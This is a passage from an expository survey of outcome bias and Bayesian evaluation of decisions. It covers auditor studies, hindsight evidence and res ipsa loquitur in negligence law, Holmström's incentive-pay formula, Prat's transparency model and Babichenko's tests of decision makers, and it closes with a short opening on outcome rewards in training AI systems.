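They judged each person against what a Bayesian would conclude from that person's own prior beliefs. Two people can rightly reach different conclusions from the same news. If one initially sees a 1% chance of negligence and the other sees a 50% chance, they should still disagree widely after a company collapses, and their disagreement alone doesn't show that either is biased. A researcher who compares only the average opinions of people who did and did not hear about the collapse can't tell whether either of these two people misjudged the evidence.

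Peecher and Piercey expected errors in both directions. They took this prediction from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. According to that theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Tversky and Kahneman later proposed a formula for this, in which a person treats a probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

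With the estimate of $\gamma = 0.61$ for gambles that offer gains, the formula implies that people treat a 10% chance roughly as 19% and a 90% chance roughly as 71%. It leaves a probability of a little over a third unchanged, raises smaller ones and lowers larger ones.

To see what this would mean for an auditor, suppose that a collapse is nine times as likely after a negligent audit as after a careful one. The table applies Bayes' rule to three different priors and then distorts the answers by the formula. (The numbers are illustrations, not Peecher and Piercey's data.)

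| Probability of negligence before the collapse | Correct probability afterwards | Probability after distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 17% |
| 5% | 32% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 71% |

All three evaluators think worse of the auditor after the collapse, so a study that tested only for a change would find one in every row. The first evaluator changes her assessment about twice as much as she should, and the second is almost exactly right. The third changes his by only 21 points instead of 40, which is too lenient to the auditor.

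Peecher and Piercey found that people showed outcome bias when their own Bayesian probability of negligence was relatively low, and what the researchers call reverse outcome bias when it was relatively high. The pattern appeared in both rich and abstract settings, which suggests that it doesn't depend on what people think of auditors. It also appeared in hindsight and foresight, so people's distorted memory of what they thought before the bad news is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

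Telling people to ignore the outcome would make their judgments worse if they already react to it too little. It would help the first evaluator in the table, but it would move the third from 71% back towards 50%, when the right answer is 90%. Anyone trying to correct outcome bias therefore needs to know how likely negligence was in the first place.

Random error can produce a similar pattern. If people report their prior beliefs inaccurately, some of those with the lowest calculated answers will have understated their suspicions by accident. Their final judgments will then tend to be higher than the calculated answers, even if they reason correctly. For the same reason, people with the highest calculated answers will tend to give lower final judgments than calculated. A researcher can avoid this problem by fixing the prior and the likelihoods, for example with coloured balls in urns, instead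 of relying on participants' reported beliefs.

*What if you are not Bayesian?* reports partly similar results from two experiments on a different subject, in which people revised their own estimates of the chance of a recession after receiving new information. When the information was equally reliable whether or not a recession was coming, they tended to overreact if their initial estimate was low and underreact if it was high. When its reliability depended on whether a recession was coming, they tended to underreact in general. Results of decisions are usually more like the second kind of information. In the running example, sound decisions succeed 80% of the time but unsound ones fail only 50% of the time, so the result points to the right verdict more often when the decision was sound. If people respond to results in the same way, they may often give them too little weight.

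These findings are compatible with Baron and Hershey's. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, the surgeons and gamblers mostly made defensible choices and participants knew the odds, so the correct probability of a bad decision was low. Peecher and Piercey also found that people overreact to outcomes when that probability is low. Together, the studies suggest that people are too hard on unlucky decision makers who probably did nothing wrong, and may be too easy on those who probably decided badly.

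### Assuming that others knew what one knows now

Evaluators can also misjudge what the decision maker knew. In *Information Projection* (2012), Kristóf Madarász proposed a model in which people overestimate how much of their information others share. An evaluator who has learned something since the decision overestimates the chance that the decision maker knew it too. She can then apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because she starts with the wrong probabilities.

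Suppose 70% of physicians are skilled, and that skilled physicians treat a certain kind of patient successfully 80% of the time and unskilled ones 50%. An evaluator later sees a test result that nobody had at the time. If the physicians had seen it, skilled ones would always have succeeded and unskilled ones would have succeeded 60% of the time. If the evaluator wrongly thinks there was an even chance that the physician had seen the result, she will expect a success rate of 90% from a skilled physician and 55% from an unskilled one.

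After a success, she will put the probability that the physician is skilled at 79%, which is also the correct figure. After a failure, she will put it at 34%, when it should be 48%. Successes really occur 71% of the time, so her average opinion will be

$$0.71 \times 0.79 + 0.29 \times 0.34 \approx 0.66$$

Correct updating would have left it at 0.70. Madarász shows that biased evaluators underestimate experts on average in this way.

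A researcher can use this fall in the average to distinguish projection from the reasonable inference that the decision maker probably had some private information. Measuring it requires knowing what people thought before they heard the result, which most experiments on outcome bias didn't record. Baron and Hershey's experiment with the two decks did, and 23 participants became more willing to let the student choose while 21 became less willing, which shows no sign of an average fall. But nobody could have known which card would come up, so that game may be a poor test for projection.

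The model also predicts that experts who expect evaluators to make this error will rely too much on information that substitutes for what the evaluator will learn later, and too little on information that complements it. A physician might order an unnecessary biopsy because it would reveal now what would otherwise come out later, when people would think she should have known it. She might avoid a useful but ambiguous X-ray because a shadow that means little now will look like an obvious tumour to someone who knows where the tumour was.

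## Bad outcomes as evidence of negligence in court

People rarely sue over a decision that turned out well, so most decisions that courts examine ended badly. Judges disagree about whether a bad outcome may count as evidence that someone acted unreasonably. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) illustrates the disagreement with *Sherrod v. Berry*, an American case about a police shooting.

Officer Berry stopped a car whose passenger matched the description of a robber, and had to order the two men three times to raise their hands. He testified that the driver, Ronald Sherrod, then made a "quick movement" into his coat as if reaching for a weapon. Berry shot him dead, and a search found no weapon. Sherrod's father sued. The jury heard that his son had been unarmed and awarded more than $1.6 million, but in 1988 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial by eight votes to three. The majority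 held that whether Sherrod was armed was irrelevant, because the jury had to judge Berry by what he knew when he fired.

Berry could not have known that Sherrod was unarmed. But the jury also had to decide what Berry saw, and he had a strong motive to describe Sherrod's movement as threatening. The dissenting judges thought the fact that Sherrod was unarmed could help the jury judge both the movement and Berry's credibility. Suppose jurors initially think it equally likely that Sherrod made the quick movement Berry described or a harmless one. Suppose also that 40% of drivers who make such a quick movement are unarmed, compared with 80% of those who make a harmless one. Learning that Sherrod was unarmed should then lower the jurors' probability that Berry described the movement accurately from 50% to 33%.

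The majority treated a rule for judging Berry as if it were also a rule for finding out what he saw. Wittlin concludes that courts should usually admit this kind of evidence, but most have followed the majority.

### When a judge should let the jury hear the outcome

Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Wittlin applies this to outcomes by comparing the two sides' accounts of what happened. An outcome is relevant if it is more probable under one account than under the other, and its weight depends on the likelihood ratio. She adds that the outcome must bear on a question of fact, so once jurors know what the risks were, it can't help them decide which risks are acceptable.

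In her example, a father who looks after his children's money bets half of it on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing it. Jurors who know the odds have to decide whether a prudent person would take that risk, and the result of the spin can't help them. Similarly, suppose one treatment costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a patient, while another costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Whether the patient lives can't show which treatment was the better use of money.

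Whether someone read a situation reasonably is harder to classify. Wittlin imagines a defendant accused of assault who claims self-defence because the victim's face and posture convinced her that he was about to stab her. Even if the jury has a photograph of the moment, the fact that he had a knife might be evidence that her fear was reasonable, because someone who was there may notice things that a photograph doesn't show. Wittlin expects courts to leave such questions to the jurors' own judgment in ordinary negligence cases, but to allow evidence about them when the defendant is a professional whose standards jurors don't know. Hedden's argument about doubt suggests that this distinction is too sharp, because jurors can be unsure what a careful driver would have concluded from the state of a road as well as what a careful surgeon would have concluded from a scan.

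Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jurors, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Most courts don't apply this rule when a judge decides the case without a jury. Wittlin advises judges to consider whether admitting evidence of the outcome or excluding it is more likely to lead to a wrong verdict.

Suppose the other evidence gives a 40% probability that the defendant was negligent, meaning that he failed to take reasonable care. In a civil case, the plaintiff should win if the probability is above 50%. If the bad outcome is 1.2 times as likely after negligence as after reasonable care, it should raise the probability only to 44%. Jurors who treat it as 3 times as likely will raise the probability to 67% and find against the defendant, so the judge should exclude evidence of the outcome.

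But if the ratio really is 3, the right probability is 67% and the plaintiff should win. Jurors who treat the ratio as 6 will be too confident, at 80%, but will still reach the right verdict. If the judge excludes the outcome, they will stay at 40% and wrongly find for the defendant. An overreaction therefore does harm only when it changes the verdict. To apply this test, though, a judge has to guess how strongly jurors will overreact, and the experiments give no reliable figure for that.

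### Accidents that suggest negligence by themselves

Sometimes a plaintiff has almost no evidence except the outcome. In the English case of *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. One judge remarked that in some cases *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), meaning that the accident alone is evidence of negligence. Courts have since applied this doctrine to sponges left inside surgical patients, cars that run off empty roads and livestock that escape onto highways. American courts usually require an accident that "ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence".

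Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that this formula misleads courts, and compares two decisions of the Oregon Supreme Court. In *Brannon v. Wood* (1968), a man was left paralysed from the waist down after going into hospital to have a tumour removed from his back. The court said the plaintiff had to show that such injuries were usually due to negligence when they occurred, not just that they were rare. In *Dacus v. Miller* (1971), ear surgery left a patient's face partly paralysed, and an expert testified that this did not ordinarily happen when surgeons took due care. The court held that this testimony was enough to support an inference of negligence, although the patient lost the appeal for another reason.

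An injury can be very rare after careful surgery without being good evidence of negligence. Suppose that 1% of operations are negligent, and that a certain injury follows 10% of negligent operations and 0.1% of careful ones. Out of 100,000 operations, these are the expected numbers:

| | Injured | Not injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Careful | 99 | 98,901 | 99,000 |
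| Total | 199 | 99,801 | 100,000 |

The injury is 100 times as likely after negligence as after care, yet only 100 of the 199 injured patients, about half, had a negligent surgeon. An expert could truthfully testify that the injury does not ordinarily occur when surgeons take care, because it follows only one in a thousand careful operations. The court in *Dacus* would presumably have accepted that testimony. But if juries always inferred negligence from the injury, they would wrongly find 99 of these 199 surgeons negligent.

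The prior odds of negligence are 1 to 99, so the odds after the injury are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 100 \approx 1.01$$

Negligence is therefore more likely than not only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against negligence, which here are 99 to 1. In one of Kaye's own examples, 10% of surgeons are negligent, and harm follows 90% of negligent operations and 10% of careful ones. Harm is nine times as likely after negligence, so when harm occurs, the probability of negligence is exactly 50%. If the operation is so dangerous that 80% of careful ones also end in harm, the probability is only 11%.

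The 50.3% probability in the table would be just enough for the plaintiff to win. If 0.9% of operations were negligent instead of 1%, the probability would be 47.6% and the surgeon should win. Nobody is likely to know the rate of negligence that precisely, so an injury of this kind isn't enough to decide the case. A forgotten sponge is probably strong enough evidence by itself. If surgical teams leave one behind in 1% of negligent operations and 0.001% of careful ones, the same calculation gives a probability of negligence of about 91%. Wittlin points out that a sponge may do a patient less harm than a fatal heart attack after surgery and still be much stronger evidence of malpractice.

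Judge Richard Posner has argued that jurors should ideally begin with even odds, so that neither side has an advantage. Wittlin replies that jurors who want the truth should begin with their best estimate of how common negligence is, then update on the harm. A juror who started at even odds and then applied a likelihood ratio of 100 would be 99% sure that the surgeon was negligent, when the right figure is about 50%. Even odds would be a good starting point in this example only if the juror had already taken the injury into account and did not count it again.

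### Missing evidence

A jury also knows what other evidence the plaintiff has produced. In one of Kaye's examples, a light aircraft disappears in fair weather, and a passenger's widow argues that such planes rarely crash unless the pilot makes a mistake. She could have called the airport employee who was selling fuel when the pilot took off to testify about whether the pilot had bought enough. If she didn't call the employee, the testimony probably wouldn't have helped her.

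Suppose that the patient in the surgical example could have called a nurse who was in the operating room but didn't, and that patients are three times as likely to leave out such a witness if the surgeon was careful than if the surgeon was negligent. The probability of negligence then falls from about 50% to about 25%. For this reason, Kaye would usually require a plaintiff who relies on general accident rates to show that the accident is much more likely with negligence than without it. He makes an exception for plaintiffs who have no access to better evidence, as long as the defendant offers no evidence of having taken care.

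"Much more likely" improves on the usual formula but is still vague. In the surgical example, the injury is 100 times as likely after negligence, which is barely enough even before the jury considers the missing nurse. Kaye doesn't think jurors should have to estimate all the probabilities, so some vagueness is hard to avoid. It would help to ask an expert directly what share of such injuries result from negligence, as the court in effect did in *Brannon*.

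A defendant's silence can also be evidence. The patient was unconscious, but the surgeon may be able to explain what happened. If surgeons who know what happened are three times as likely to offer no explanation when they were negligent as when they were not, silence raises the probability of negligence in the example from about 50% to about 75%. Wittlin therefore expects that admitting outcomes will lead defendants to produce better evidence. In California, according to Wilkinson, once *res ipsa loquitur* applies, the court presumes negligence and the defendant has to produce evidence to disprove or explain it.

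### Bias or rational updating

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether jurors give bad outcomes a reasonable amount of weight. Behavioural scholars rely on experiments. *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (Rachlinski, 2000) describes one by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in which participants considered a precaution that would cost $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage to a bakery. The precaution was worth taking if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. Of the participants who decided in advance, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Others heard the same evidence after learning that nobody had taken the precaution and the flood had occurred, and 57% of them found the failure to take it negligent.

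Rational-choice scholars, including Posner, and Kelman, Fallas and Folger (1998), reply that what psychologists call hindsight bias may be ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 70% chance that the yearly risk of a flood was 5% and a 30% chance that it was 15%. Her average estimate is 8%, so she would reject the precaution. After a flood, she should raise that estimate to about 10.6% and accept the precaution. If many jurors start this close to the threshold for accepting it, a small and reasonable revision can change many verdicts.

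This explains only part of the flood result. Both groups heard the same evidence, so, as in the railway experiment, the outcome gave people good reason to revise their judgments only if they doubted what that evidence showed. Yes-or-no verdicts don't show how far each person revised, so we can't separate reasonable revision from bias. Peecher and Piercey's auditor study avoided this problem by comparing people's judgments with Bayesian answers calculated from their own estimates.

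Kelman and colleagues also found that when people could easily calculate the odds of an outcome, learning that it had happened did not change how probable they thought it had been. This supports the rational-choice side of the debate over hindsight bias, since a Bayesian who is certain of the odds has no reason to revise them. But it doesn't rule out outcome bias among jurors, since Baron and Hershey's participants knew the exact odds at roulette and still thought better of gamblers who won.

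Kelman and colleagues do not think that outcomes are always relevant, either. They imagine a weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a Saturday that turns out dry, and say that this should not affect a judgment of whether the forecast was reasonable. Wittlin thinks it should, unless no meteorologist could have foreseen what happened. If it rains on 80% of the days for which a good forecaster gives that figure, but only 50% of those for which a careless one does, a dry Saturday is 2.5 times as likely after a careless forecast, so it is weak evidence against the forecaster.

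Outcomes affect jurors much more in some studies than in others. In an experiment reported by Wittlin, 9% of participants found a therapist negligent when they did not know what her patient had done, and 24% did when they knew that he had been violent. This shift was smaller than in the flood case. Telling jurors to guard against hindsight made no significant difference in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment. In another, by Stallard and Worthington, a defence lawyer's warning reduced findings of negligence from 57% to 37%, compared with 29% among participants who did not know the outcome. Judges may do better than jurors. A study of 900 judges found them equally likely to decide that the police had good grounds for a search whether or not they knew its result.

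Rachlinski thinks that courts have no practical way to judge a decision as it looked beforehand, and that they have adapted to this. They exclude evidence that a defendant made repairs after an accident, accept customary practice as a defence for doctors, and don't hold company directors liable for negligent business decisions. They also refuse to let a suit proceed when the only evidence of negligence or fraud is a bad outcome. Likelihood ratios can explain much of the apparent conflict with *res ipsa loquitur*, because careful businesses fail far more often than careful warehouses drop barrels on people. Rachlinski concedes that courts may overreact to hindsight bias, since some of these rules also exclude useful evidence.

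### How rational updating can distort people's care

In *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, Pelled (2023) assumes that judges and jurors update rationally but argues that they should still disregard outcomes in most cases. He says that even rational use of this evidence skews a court's view of what the defendant did and distorts people's incentives to obey the law.

Suppose that half of the drivers on a road keep to the limit of 50 and half drive at 60. Accidents happen on 1 in 10,000 trips at the lower speed and 2 in 10,000 at the higher one. After an accident, a rational court should raise the probability that the driver was speeding from 50% to 67%. This is correct for accidents as a group, but it moves the court further from the truth about every driver who kept to the limit. A safe trip should lower the probability very slightly, but safe trips don't lead to court cases, so drivers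 who obey the limit appear in court only when the outcome counts against them. If the other evidence about their speed is uncertain, the accident may be enough to make them lose.

Pelled builds on work by Calfee and Craswell about people who can't be sure how a court will judge their conduct. Uncertainty gives them less reason to comply, because courts sometimes punish people who complied and fail to punish people who didn't. But it also gives them a reason to take extra care, which makes punishment less likely. If courts tend to overestimate how badly people behaved, people have more reason to be careful, and may become too careful. Drivers might drive at 40 where 50 is safe, and physicians might order tests their patients don't need.

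Pelled makes an exception for outcomes that can count either for or against the defendant. *Sherrod v. Berry* may be an example, since a gun in Sherrod's coat would have supported Berry's account. He also accepts outcome evidence where the law otherwise gives people too little reason to comply, perhaps because few victims sue. Courts can't always exclude the outcome, since the plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove harm. In those cases Pelled would change the rules of conduct to allow for the distortion, perhaps by setting a speed limit slightly higher than would otherwise be best.

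Wittlin and Pelled could agree on every probability in a case and still disagree about whether a court should consider the outcome. Wittlin's test is meant to reach the right verdict on past conduct, while Pelled is concerned with future behaviour. If a court ignored the accidents on the imaginary road, it would be more lenient towards drivers who kept to the limit, but also towards the speeding drivers who had two thirds of the accidents. Wittlin accepts a similar trade-off for company directors. A failed venture might be evidence that they took too little care, but courts protect them from liability for negligence so that they will take risks that benefit shareholders.

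## Rewarding results compared with inferring from them

A hospital that pays a surgeon a bonus when her patients survive might be treating their survival as evidence that she decided well. It might also be paying the bonus as an incentive to decide carefully next time, whatever it thinks of her last decision. Wittlin and Pelled's disagreement about courts depended on this difference between evidence and incentive.

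Economists have studied the incentive in detail, usually in models where an employer can see an employee's results but not her effort. "Effort" can mean anything burdensome to the employee that makes success more likely, such as gathering information before a decision.

### A bonus for effort that nobody doubts

Suppose that effort costs an employee 1, in the same units as her pay, and raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 80%. She is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about how much she gains on average. If the employer pays a bonus of $b$ for success, working is at least as good for her as not working when

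$$0.8b - 1 \ge 0.5b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \ge \frac{1}{0.3} \approx 3.33$$

She is indifferent at a bonus of 3.33. A bonus of 3.50 gives her a small reason to work, because she then gains 1.80 on average by working and 1.75 by not working.

Now suppose the employer offers a bonus of 3.50 to 100 such employees. She can work out that they will all make the effort, and that about 80 will succeed and 20 will fail. Those who fail get no bonus, although she knows they worked as hard as the others. She was already certain that each of them would work, so by Bayes' rule their failure can't lower that probability.

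She may be tempted to pay them anyway, but if employees expect that, they will get 3.50 whatever happens and can save themselves the effort. Their success rate would fall to 50%, and she could no longer be sure that anyone had worked. The bonus gives employees a reason to work only if she commits to the rule beforehand and keeps to it even when she doesn't blame those who fail.

Real employers are less certain, so a failure is usually also evidence about whether the employee worked. If 10 of the 100 employees don't work despite the bonus, about 5 of them will fail, along with 18 of the 90 who work. A failure then raises the probability that an employee didn't work from 10% to about 22%. The employer might reasonably use that figure when deciding whom to promote, but it doesn't affect the bonus, which all 23 who fail lose. Withholding the bonus counts as resulting only if she also concludes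 that each of the 23 probably didn't work.

### Holmström's pay formula

Risk-neutral employees don't mind that their pay depends partly on luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that an employer gains nothing by monitoring their effort. In the example, the employer could cut the basic wage by the average value of the bonus, and would then spend no more than if she could see who worked. But most people want extra pay for bearing risk, so the employer has to weigh the incentive against that cost.

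Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how she should do this. Moral hazard is the problem that arises when people share a risk and one of them can privately affect it. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a simpler version of the formula for an employee who chooses between high and low effort:

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right]$$

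- $s(x)$ is what the employee receives after result $x$.
- $u'(s(x))$ is the satisfaction she would get from a little more pay at that point. It falls as pay rises, so a larger left-hand side means higher pay.
- $f_H(x)$ and $f_L(x)$ are the probabilities of the result after high and low effort.
- $\lambda$ sets the general level of pay, which must be high enough for her to take the job.
- $\mu$ reflects how difficult it is to make effort worth her while. If it were zero, her pay would be fixed.

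The bracket is the benefit of paying more after a result, divided by the cost. An extra unit of satisfaction after result $x$ increases the employee's gain from working by $f_H(x) - f_L(x)$. Since she does work, the employer has to provide it with probability $f_H(x)$. The bracket is positive when effort makes the result more likely and negative when effort makes it less likely.

Suppose that pay of $s$ gives the employee $\sqrt{s}$ units of satisfaction, that effort reduces her satisfaction by one unit, and that another job would give her four units. If she succeeds 80% of the time with effort and 50% without it, the bracket in the formula is 0.375 for a success and −1.5 for a failure. Then $\lambda$ is 10 and $\mu$ is about 3.56, so she should receive 32.1 after a success and 5.4 after a failure. If the employer could see her effort, a fixed wage of 25 would be enough. Because the employer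 can't, the average wage is about 26.8, and the extra 1.8 compensates her for the risk.

The employee earns 19.6 less than the fixed wage after a failure but only 7.1 more after a success. Failure is the stronger evidence because its likelihood ratio is 0.4, compared with 1.6 for success, as in the earlier example of sound and unsound decisions. These ratios determine how far pay departs from the fixed wage. When a higher profit is less favorable evidence about effort than a lower one, as in Milgrom's example of luck and effort, the employer should therefore pay the employee less for it.

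An evaluator applying Bayes' rule would use the same likelihood ratios as the pay formula, but would also need a prior, which the formula doesn't include. Holmström says that the employer (the principal) sets the employee's (the agent's) pay "as if the principal were making inferences about the agent's choice". He finds this surprising because, in the model, the employer already knows that the employee will work and has "nothing to infer" when the result arrives. In a 1979 footnote, he had admitted that describing the formula as inference was not quite accurate, though he thought the description matched how people reason in practice.

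### What else should affect pay

Employers often know more than the final result. Holmström proved that an extra signal $y$ makes a better contract possible if and only if it is evidence about effort beyond what the result $x$ already provides. This is the informativeness principle. The signal is useless when its probability can be separated from effort in this way, with $e$ standing for effort:

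$$f(x, y \mid e) = g(x \mid e)\,h(y \mid x)$$

Effort appears in $g$ but not in $h$, so once the employer knows the result, the signal provides no further information about effort.

Suppose, for example, that a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglars take. The size of the loss is then no further evidence about the precautions, so an insurer who doesn't mind risk should charge a fixed deductible after any break-in and pay for the rest. Charging more for a larger loss would make sense only if the precautions also affected the size of the loss.

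A signal can also help by showing what luck contributed. In another of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine is likely to run, but a part he doesn't maintain can also fail. If the employer can tell which part failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when it was the part outside his control. That failure is no evidence against his work, and the parts he maintains had lasted until then, which counts in his favour.

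Even a very noisy signal has some value in the model, although it may be worth less than it costs to collect. The most informative signal is effort. An employer who could see it would have no reason to pay by results, because she would learn nothing more from them about what the employee did. Similarly, an evaluator who knows all of a decision maker's information and reasons would learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from its outcome.

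One of the proof's technical assumptions, as Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) note in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, is that the first-order approach is valid. This roughly means that if an employer makes small changes in effort unattractive to a worker, all other changes are unattractive too.

The principle is also harder to apply when a job involves more than one kind of effort. The price of oil is a matter of luck for an oil executive, but Holmström generally advises against completely removing its effect from her pay, because this would distort her decisions about investment. He also mentions Wells Fargo, where strong incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

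### When the judgment is the reward

People who care about their reputations have a reason to influence what an evaluator infers about them, even when no money is at stake. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that letting the evaluator see their decisions can therefore be harmful, although letting the evaluator see the consequences helps.

His main example can be illustrated with a fund manager. The market is equally likely to rise or fall, and she has to buy before a rise or sell before a fall. Half of all managers are good. A good manager always recognises a coming rise, but before a fall her signal is no better than a coin toss. A bad manager's signal is no better than a coin toss in either case. Neither the manager nor her investors know which kind she is, and she wants them to think she is good.

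If investors see only whether she was right, her best plan is to be right as often as possible. She therefore follows her signal, which is correct five times in eight. A success raises the investors' probability that she is good from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. (Prat gives 40% for a failure, but this must be a slip, because the average of the two posteriors would then be above the prior.)

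If investors also see whether she bought or sold, and expect her to follow her signal, they will reach these probabilities that she is good:

| | Market rises | Market falls |
|---|---|---|
| She bought | 67% | 50% |
| She sold | 0% | 50% |

Buying never looks worse than selling, and it looks much better if the market rises. So a manager will buy even when her signal favours selling. Once investors realise this, they can't infer her signal from a purchase. In equilibrium her choice doesn't depend on her signal, so she is right only half the time and investors learn nothing about her ability.

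This happens only when one signal is much better news about ability than the other. If good managers also recognised at least 75% of coming falls, a manager would have reason to follow a signal to sell even when investors could see her trades. Seeing the trades would then help investors judge her without changing her choices.

Prat's result doesn't contradict Holmström's. Employers in Holmström's model can fix in advance how pay will depend on everything they see. Investors in Prat's model can't make such a contract, and will draw whatever conclusions the evidence supports. Once the manager has acted on her signal, they would like to see the trade, but they may do better to promise beforehand not to look. They also see the trade without the signal behind it, which lets the manager pretend to have had a different signal.

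Fear of failure keeps the manager honest, so concealing decisions matters most when people rarely learn the consequences. Prat therefore expects institutions to keep a decision secret until its effects begin to show, and notes that Swedes have no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it. He also cites evidence that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors watched the pension managers closely and discussed strategy with them. This fits his theory, but other differences between the funds could also explain it.

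*Costly transparency* (2012) adds that when everyone already has a sufficiently strong expectation about the state of the world, the employer should never choose to see both an expert's action and its consequences. It is best to see only the consequences or only the action, depending on the circumstances.

### A contest between a decision maker and an adviser

Critics of a decision often say that another choice would have turned out better, and usually nobody can check. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether the public can still find out who knows more. His main example is a government and an opposition, where voters see the results of the government's policies but never what the opposition's policies would have produced.

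In each period of Babichenko's model, a decision maker and an adviser each name one of several options. The public sees both choices, but only the result of the decision maker's choice. One of the two knows everything the other knows, plus something that would allow better choices, and the public doesn't know which one. A scoring test assigns a number to each combination of the two choices and the visible result, then averages the numbers over time. The decision maker wins if the average is above zero, and the adviser wins if it is below. A rule made in advance decides ties. Babichenko assumes that both care only about winning, which he admits is extreme.

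If they choose simultaneously, a scoring test can identify the better informed of the two. With two options, the decision maker gains the value of the result if the adviser named the same option, and loses that value if he named the other one. Ties go to her. (With $n$ options, she loses the value divided by $n-1$, because it is harder to match him.)

Suppose one option is worth 9 and the other 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If only the adviser knows which is better, he can name the worse one every time. The decision maker will pick the better option half the time whatever she does, so she loses 9 half the time and gains 1 the other half. Her average is −4, and he wins. If only she knows which is better, she can toss a coin. As far as he knows, each option is worth 5 on average, so he gains nothing by naming either. The average is zero, and she wins the tie.

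The test identifies the right person, but the adviser won by recommending the worse option and the decision maker won without using what she knew. The harm to the public is clearest when both know which option is worth 9 and which is worth 1. If the decision maker chose the better option too often, the adviser could name the other one and make her lose. In equilibrium, she chooses the better option only 10% of the time, which balances her expected gains and losses ($0.1 \times 9 = 0.9 \times 1$). The public receives 1.8 on average, although it could have had 9 from the better option or an average of 5 from a coin toss.

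Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed person and guarantee more than half of the welfare the decision maker could get by using her information well. Choosing by coin toss already secures half. His proof uses a safe option and a long shot. Suppose the safe option is worth 100 and the long shot is worth either 1,000,000 or 1.

If the chance of the million is 1%, the risky option is worth about 10,000 on average, and the decision maker must take it at least about half the time to get more than half of that. If the chance is zero, she must take the safe option at least about half the time. But any test that identifies the better-informed person makes her choose at random, with probabilities that depend on average scores. These scores change in a straight line as the chance of the million goes from 0% to 100%, so a fall from 1% to zero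 can do little to discourage her from taking the risky option. If she takes it much more than half the time when the chance is 1%, she will also do so when the chance is zero and the option is almost worthless.

Governments usually act first, and oppositions respond. Babichenko proves that no scoring test can identify the better-informed person in every case when one person sees the other's choice before choosing. Such a test would have to let an uninformed second mover average a score of zero, so it would have to award ties to the first mover. The scores would then have to reflect which option was better, but that depends on the results of both options, and the public sees the result of only one.

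### One safe option and one risky one

Many decisions are between a risky project and a safe option whose value everyone knows. In this special case, a scoring test can work if the adviser speaks before the decision maker chooses. The decision maker scores zero if she takes the safe option, worth $c$. If she takes the risky option and it yields $u$, she scores $u - c$ if he advised the safe option and $c - u$ if he advised the risky one. Ties go to the adviser.

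Suppose the safe option is worth 2 and the risky one yields 3 or 1. A better-informed adviser can always recommend the better option, so the decision maker can't expect to gain by taking the risk, and the adviser wins. A better-informed decision maker can win if she takes the risky option only when she knows that the adviser is wrong. If he recommends the safe option when the risky one has a 75% chance of yielding 3, she takes the risk and scores 0.5 on average. If he recommends the risky option when that chance is only 25%, she also takes it and scores 0.5 on average, because it will probably yield 1 and show that his advice was wrong.

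When the adviser is right to recommend the risky option, taking it would give the decision maker a negative score on average. If she wants the highest score, she therefore takes the safe option, even though it is the worse choice.

If the decision maker moves first, no scoring test works even in this special case. She can always take the safe option, and an adviser who knows that the risky option was better can't prove it, because nobody sees the risky option's result. Penalising the safe option doesn't solve the problem, because either an adviser who knew less could then sometimes win, or a decision maker who knew less could win by always taking the risk.

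### Asking for forecasts

Babichenko shows that even when nobody tries to beat the test, and a decision maker and an adviser both honestly choose what they think best, the public may be unable to tell who is better informed. In his example, they agree on the safe option a third of the time and on the risky one a third of the time. In the remaining periods, the decision maker takes the safe option and the adviser recommends the risky one. The risky option would have succeeded in 80% of those disagreements if the adviser is better informed, and in 40% if the decision maker is. Since the decision maker never takes the risky option when they disagree, the public record is the same in both cases.

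When the two choose simultaneously, the public can avoid the conflict with welfare by using a test other than a scoring test. For instance, it could test them only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which make up 1% of the first 10,000, and give the decision maker a small reward for good results in the other periods. Babichenko shows that such a test can identify the better-informed person with a probability as close to 100% as one likes, while the public loses nothing in the long run. But if the decision maker moves first, no test for which the resulting game has an equilibrium can both lead her to choose the best option every time and identify the better-informed person.

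A more practical solution is to make both of them forecast the result of the option the decision maker takes, and compare their average squared errors. Suppose a risky option has a 75% chance of yielding 3 and otherwise yields 1. Someone who knows this will forecast 2.5 and have an average squared error of 0.75, while someone who thinks the chance is 50% will forecast 2 and have an average squared error of 1. Nobody needs to see the result of the other option, and the public can again add a small reward for good results. A hospital could do something similar by asking surgeons to record their estimate of each patient's risk before operating. Reviewers could then compare each surgeon's estimates with how often her patients died.

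## Outcome rewards in the training of AI systems

Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning reward it for results, much as Holmström's employer pays an employee for results. The system tries something, a program scores the result, and the training procedure makes whatever the system did more or less likely in future. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final result, such as whether a piece of code passed its tests. Process supervision instead scores the steps that led to the result. Systems can learn to make good choices from outcome rewards, even though these rewards take no account of the reasons for a choice.

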